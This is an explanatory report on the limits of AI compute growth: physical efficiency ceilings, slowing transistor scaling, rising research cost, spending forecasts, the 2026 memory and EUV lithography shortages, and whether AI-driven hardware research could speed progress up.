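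Spending on compute was still growing in late 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals include the cost of serving users, so they show that the companies could afford much larger training runs, but not how large the runs were.

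## Models of how long the growth can last

A trend line alone doesn't show why growth might end. Physical limits, the cost of research, and the supply of money and machines can each be a reason to expect an end, sometimes years before the growth rate changes enough to detect.

### The least energy a calculation can use

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release heat of at least

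k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Erasure turns two possible states into one, and the lost information has to end up in the surroundings as heat. Ordinary circuits do this constantly. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 does not reveal which of the other three combinations produced it.

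Real chips need far more energy than Landauer's limit. A transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times the minimum to hold a bit reliably, and each operation switches many transistors and charges the wires between them. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far CMOS, the technology in nearly all current chips, could go. Their formula is

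energy per operation = energy per switch × switches + capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²

| Input, for one 4-bit operation | Assumed range for the best possible chip |
|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules |
| Transistors switched, and wires charged | 30 to 3,000 |
| Capacitance of the wires | a tenth of today's value, up to today's value |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
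| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts (about 0.7 today) |

Thousands of random draws from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule for the maximum efficiency. At that efficiency, one operation would still use about 70,000 times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a single bit.

To compare the ceiling with the H100 at 16 bits, Ho and colleagues assumed that energy rises with the square of the number of bits. On that basis, chips could become about 207 times as efficient as the H100. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, so the range within one standard deviation is roughly 40 to 1,000 times.

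Ho and colleagues give no dates, but past growth rates allow estimates. If efficiency keeps rising by 40% a year, which is Rahman's estimate for leading AI chips, a 207-fold gain from the H100's launch in 2022 would take until about 2038. The one-standard-deviation range is 2033 to 2043. At 26% a year, the rate in Epoch AI's older estimate for 32-bit arithmetic, the central date is 2045.

Nvidia's later chips are still far below the ceiling. At 16 bits, the B300 of 2025 does about 2 × 10^12 operations per joule, which is only 45% more than the H100 and about 140 times below the ceiling. At 4 bits, where Nvidia concentrated its effort, the gap is a factor of about 350. It is larger because real chips gain less from shorter numbers than the square rule implies. Nvidia's tiny 4-bit test chip reached 95.6 trillion operations per joule, within a factor of 50 of the ceiling, so known techniques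 can probably close much of the gap.

The ceiling applies only to current technology. Ho and colleagues exclude optical connections, analogue chips, designs that compute inside the memory, and reversible circuits, which recover most of the energy they use instead of turning it into heat.

A limit on efficiency also limits price-performance, because electricity costs money even if chips become free. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and five years of its electricity at about $3,000, so free H100s would make computing only 11 times cheaper. Unless electricity gets cheaper, adding the full 207-fold gain in efficiency would bring the total improvement in price-performance to about 2,300-fold, or a little over 19 years of growth at 49% a year.

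### When transistors stop shrinking

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, models speed instead of efficiency. It uses data on 1,948 graphics processors from 2006 to 2021 and explains nearly all progress in 32-bit speed with two variables, transistor size and the number of cores. In the model, both follow their past trends until they reach a limit. The limit on transistor size is mostly between 0.7 nanometres, roughly the size of one silicon atom, and 3 nanometres. After that, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors for each one, down to about the lowest number per core in any past chip, 600,000.

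The median date is 2030 for the first limit and 2033 for the second. Speed levels off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s.

These figures exclude tensor cores. The B300's ordinary 32-bit circuits run at about 0.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, just below the predicted range, but its tensor cores already exceed that range on 32-bit inputs. A plateau in ordinary 32-bit speed would therefore matter much less to AI developers than the headline suggests.

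The predicted dates are less well supported than the idea of a limit, because the model takes transistor size from the name of the manufacturing process, and these names no longer describe a physical length. On a "3-nanometre" process, the distance from one transistor gate to the next is about 48 nanometres, and in the industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite, it falls only to 38 by 2037. A process named "1.4 nanometres" would be below the model's median limit of 1.5 nanometres without any part of the transistor being that small.

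Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also leave out chips with stacked layers of transistors, which makes their ceiling too low. They assume that transistors keep shrinking at their past pace until they reach the limit, which probably makes their date too early. In the comments on *Predicting GPU Performance*, they explain that they had wanted to forecast price-performance but found future prices too hard to estimate. They do cite a forecast that covers price, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimate, in which the cost of computing levels off after a millionfold improvement. Her estimate also allows for specialised chips and cheaper manufacturing.

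### More researchers for every doubling

Growth can also slow long before a physical limit if each improvement takes more work than the last. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a given area had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The pace had stayed fairly steady only because the industry kept hiring more researchers.

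A simple calculation shows that if the industry stopped adding researchers, growth would slow gradually but never quite stop. The industry went through about 22 doublings over the period, so each needed around 14% more research than the one before. With a fixed number of researchers, a doubling that took two years would be followed by one that took 2.3, then 2.6. The first five doublings would take 13 years in total, and the sixth would take nearly four.

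A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". Chips became about 32 million times as dense over 25 doublings, so the latest doubling added far more transistors than the first, and it is not surprising that it took more people. This is a fair point about whether researchers have become less productive, but it doesn't affect a forecast of percentage growth, which depends only on how much research the next doubling needs.

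### Money, time and the debate about 2028

Training compute has grown much faster than chips have improved because developers have spent more and trained for longer, and neither increase can continue indefinitely. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum post by Vladimir Nesov, OpenAI's Abilene site would cost $22–28 billion to build, and the cost of such systems was growing 2.35× a year. At that rate, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. By about 2036, it would cost as much as the world economy produces in a year.

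Run length reaches a limit sooner, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. Suppose these improve by a factor of g a year and the developer cannot change them during a run. The run length that produces the best model by a given date is then 1 / ln g years. If only price-performance improved, at 49% a year, that length would be 2.5 years. If training methods also become three times as efficient each year, it is eight months. Runs that start at 100 days and lengthen by 1.53× a year would reach eight months in about two years.

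Nesov considered a case in which AI does not become a transformative commercial success by about 2029 and spending on the largest systems stops growing. Their computing power would then grow only as fast as price-performance, at 1.4× a year instead of 3.55×. It would have grown about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until 2050.

A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* split growth differently, into the speed per square millimetre of chip, the total area of chips that factories make, and the share of those chips that one training system uses. The share must eventually stop growing because it cannot exceed 100%.

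| Forecast | Spending or chip production | Hardware improvement | Share used by one system | Total growth per year | Years per 2,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commenter, next few years | 1.65× (production) | 1.35× per area | 1.5× | 3.3× | 6 |
| Nesov, after 2028 | 1× (spending) | 1.4× per dollar | – | 1.4× | 23 |
| Commenter, after the slowdown | 1.3× (production) | 1.2× per area | 1× | 1.56× | 17 |
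| Nesov, revised | 1.1× (spending) | 1.4× per dollar | – | 1.54× | 18 |

Nesov revised the forecast after considering how much richer the largest companies had become since the dot-com boom. The two then agreed on about 1.55× a year and moved the second 2,000-fold gain to 2045. Their agreement adds little confidence, because both sets of factors are rough guesses about the 2030s and 2040s.

Falling profit margins turned out to matter less than some commenters expected. Nesov first calculated that removing the margin on chips could cut the cost of a whole training system by at most about 60%, equivalent to 2.8 years of progress at 1.4× a year. A later reply put Nvidia's margin at about 25% of the cost of a data centre, equivalent to about ten months. In either case it would be a one-time gain, and if it came before 2030, it would make the later slowdown look sharper.

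The most important disagreement was over whether chips would keep improving at all. One commenter argued that if spending on chips stops growing, research budgets will too, and efficiency gains will then fall to nearly zero. Nesov replied that price-performance had kept improving despite many specific reasons to expect it to stop, and that the industry had not yet gained the full benefit of the money spent this decade. Another suggestion was that phone sales could pay for enough research.

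Bloom and colleagues' finding supports a position between the two. If each doubling of price-performance also needs 14% more research than the last, and research stays flat, growth of 1.4× a year would slow to about 1.2× after ten years. Over 22 years, price-performance would improve around 100-fold, far less than Nesov's 2,000-fold.

The spending forecasts already look too low. Nesov assumed a large technology company could invest $80 billion in a year. By October 2026, Amazon planned to invest $220 billion during the year and Alphabet up to $205 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML struggling to keep up with demand for chipmaking equipment* (2026). Companies investing this much could easily afford a $140 billion system in 2028. But a $770 billion system in 2030 would cost more than the $725 billion that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together had planned, as of April, for everything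 they would build in 2026.

### Shortages in 2026

Money can increase computing capacity only if suppliers can make the equipment. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reports that the five largest cloud companies had tripled their yearly investment since 2024, to more than $750 billion, while about 50 of their hardware suppliers had raised theirs by only 50%. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, had no spare capacity on its most advanced production lines, and a new factory takes two to three years to build.

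**Memory.** Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, says in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that about a third of the big technology companies' investment in 2026 goes to memory. He says memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories, so no significant new ones will open before late 2027. High-bandwidth memory makes the shortage worse because it takes about four times as much silicon per bit as ordinary memory. Higher prices also make investment grow faster than capacity. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its budget to higher prices for memory and other components.

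By 2028 or 2029, Patel expects the main bottleneck to be the lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. Making one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 2 million EUV exposures, each covering a whole wafer, the silicon disc that manufacturers cut into chips. A machine makes 75 exposures an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it can make about 590,000 a year. Producing a gigawatt of chips a year therefore takes about 3.5 machines. Patel expects around 700 machines to exist by 2030, enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they were used for nothing else.

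This limit allows a lot of growth before 2030 and much less afterwards. Companies are installing 20 to 30 gigawatts in 2026, so reaching 200 gigawatts by 2030 would mean growth of about 1.7× a year. Once all the machines are used for AI chips, adding 100 a year to a fleet of 700 would expand it by only 14%.

ASML has since raised its plans. It expected to make at least 60 EUV machines in 2026 (Jacobs, 2026, *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year*), fewer than the 70 Patel assumed. But its target for 2027 is about 85 of its standard model (Jacob, 2026, *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*), and a further 30% increase would bring 2028 to about 110. Patel expected little more than 100 even at the end of the decade. If output keeps growing 30% a year, the fleet in 2030 would be around 860 machines, 23% more than Patel's figure. The fleet grows less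 than output because many of the machines are already in place.

Even these plans fall short of demand. ASML said in October that it could not fully supply its customers in 2027 or 2028, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026), and the first part of its new site will not be ready until 2029. ASML can get more from existing machines by upgrading them, which Patel's calculation leaves out. Memory makers are responding too, with a 75% rise in ASML's memory-related equipment sales for the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

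**Packaging and power.** Joining processors and memory into one package was an earlier bottleneck, but Patel considers it much simpler to expand than chipmaking. Patel is also confident about power, though 200 gigawatts of chips would need 20–30% extra to cover cooling and losses. The three main makers of gas turbines can supply about 60 gigawatts a year, so most of the power would have to come from elsewhere. Local opposition and lawsuits also blocked or delayed $156 billion of American data centre projects in 2025, according to a count cited by Hindustan Times.

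**Finance.** The same article reports that Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle borrowed more than $100 billion between them in the first four months of 2026. The four companies planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in the previous year. Four more years of growth at that rate would take annual spending to about $7 trillion, which would require AI to earn revenue on a scale that no industry has reached so quickly.

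### Could growth speed up instead?

New designs can improve chips without smaller transistors. Patel says Nvidia's Blackwell systems ran two large language models about 20 times as fast as Hopper systems when generating 100 tokens a second for each user. Blackwell's peak speed was only two to three times Hopper's, and both used the same generation of manufacturing. Much of the gain came from faster connections between chips. Memory makers hope to stack memory cells in three dimensions around the end of the decade, which would produce many more bits per EUV exposure. Each of these changes could speed up progress for a while, but a lasting rise in the growth rate would require such changes to come more often or get bigger.

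AI could be a more lasting cause of growth if it takes over hardware research. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, analyse two feedback loops in hardware. In one, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and the resulting better chips run more and better AI. In the other, AI and robots build the factories and make more chips. Here AI replaces human engineers, whereas Kurzweil's older argument relied on giving them better tools.

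| Feedback loop | Chance that it alone makes progress accelerate | Room for improvement | Main delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip technology | about 65% | about 6 OOMs, of which 2 with current technology | months to change production, many more to make the chips |
| Chip production | about 80% | about 5 OOMs with energy captured on Earth | years to build factories |

Growth accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the result. Davidson and colleagues estimate that each doubling of all inputs to hardware research in the past led to about five doublings of FLOP/s per dollar. The finding on researchers gives nearly the same ratio, since an 18-fold increase in effort, or about four doublings, accompanied 22 doublings of density.

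The same numbers are therefore consistent with both a slowdown and an acceleration. If the number of researchers stays fixed, the 14% penalty makes each doubling slower than the last. If the researchers are AI systems and their number doubles whenever chips become twice as good, the effort grows much faster than the difficulty. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take 1.1 years and the third eight months. Performance would become infinite in under five years if this pattern continued, so it must end at some point.

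Manufacturing delays would limit growth almost at once. A better design helps only after factories have made enough of the new chips, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that matching the existing stock would take about a year. A doubling in eight months is impossible until that delay shrinks.

They also acknowledge that the fivefold ratio covers laboratories and equipment as well as thought. If thought accounts for half of the result, doubling thought alone would still give about 2.5 doublings, which is enough for acceleration. The case for acceleration is much weaker if experiments cannot be replaced. Amdahl's law then applies to research as it does to software, so if half the time goes on physical tests, infinitely fast thinking only doubles the pace.

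For chip production, the basic argument is that doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build. That alone gives exponential growth, and any improvement in the robots makes it faster. Scarce materials could slow the growth, although Davidson and colleagues argue that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. Their probabilities, which they call very rough, leave out regulation and conflict. ASML's experience suggests that delays could be long even with plenty of money, since its machines depend on thousands of suppliers and a few specialists.

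Faster research would also mean that current technology reaches its physical limit sooner. The remaining 207-fold gain in efficiency amounts to fewer than eight doublings. If AI halved the time each doubling takes, starting in 2022, the limit would arrive around 2030 instead of 2038. If the speed-up began now, it would arrive a few years after 2030. Growth could accelerate and then stop, unless the same research produced reversible circuits or some other replacement.

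### Which ceiling slows which quantity

The growth of computing capacity depends on both the efficiency of new chips and how much power they use. The table assumes that efficiency grows 1.4× a year, power use grows 1.7×, and the share in the largest training system grows 1.5×. Once lithography is the bottleneck, power use grows only 1.14× a year.

| Case | Efficiency | Capacity added per year | Largest training system |
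|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 1.4× | 2.4× | 3.6× |
| Efficiency stops improving | 1× | 1.7× | 2.6× |
| Lithography limits production | 1.4× | 1.6× | 2.4× |
| The largest system's share stops growing | 1.4× | 2.4× | 2.4× |
| All three | 1× | 1.14× | 1.14× |

With no ceiling, the capacity added each year grows at about the rate Epoch AI estimates (2.5×), and the largest system grows at about Nesov's rate (3.55×). The other rows are rougher because they assume, for example, that a gigawatt of chips always needs the same number of EUV exposures.

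Price-performance can move differently from all three columns. A shortage of memory or lithography raises prices, so a dollar may buy less computing even while chips become more efficient. A ceiling on spending could lower prices at first, as Nvidia and its suppliers cut their margins to compete for buyers. Smaller research budgets could then slow improvement in the chips themselves.
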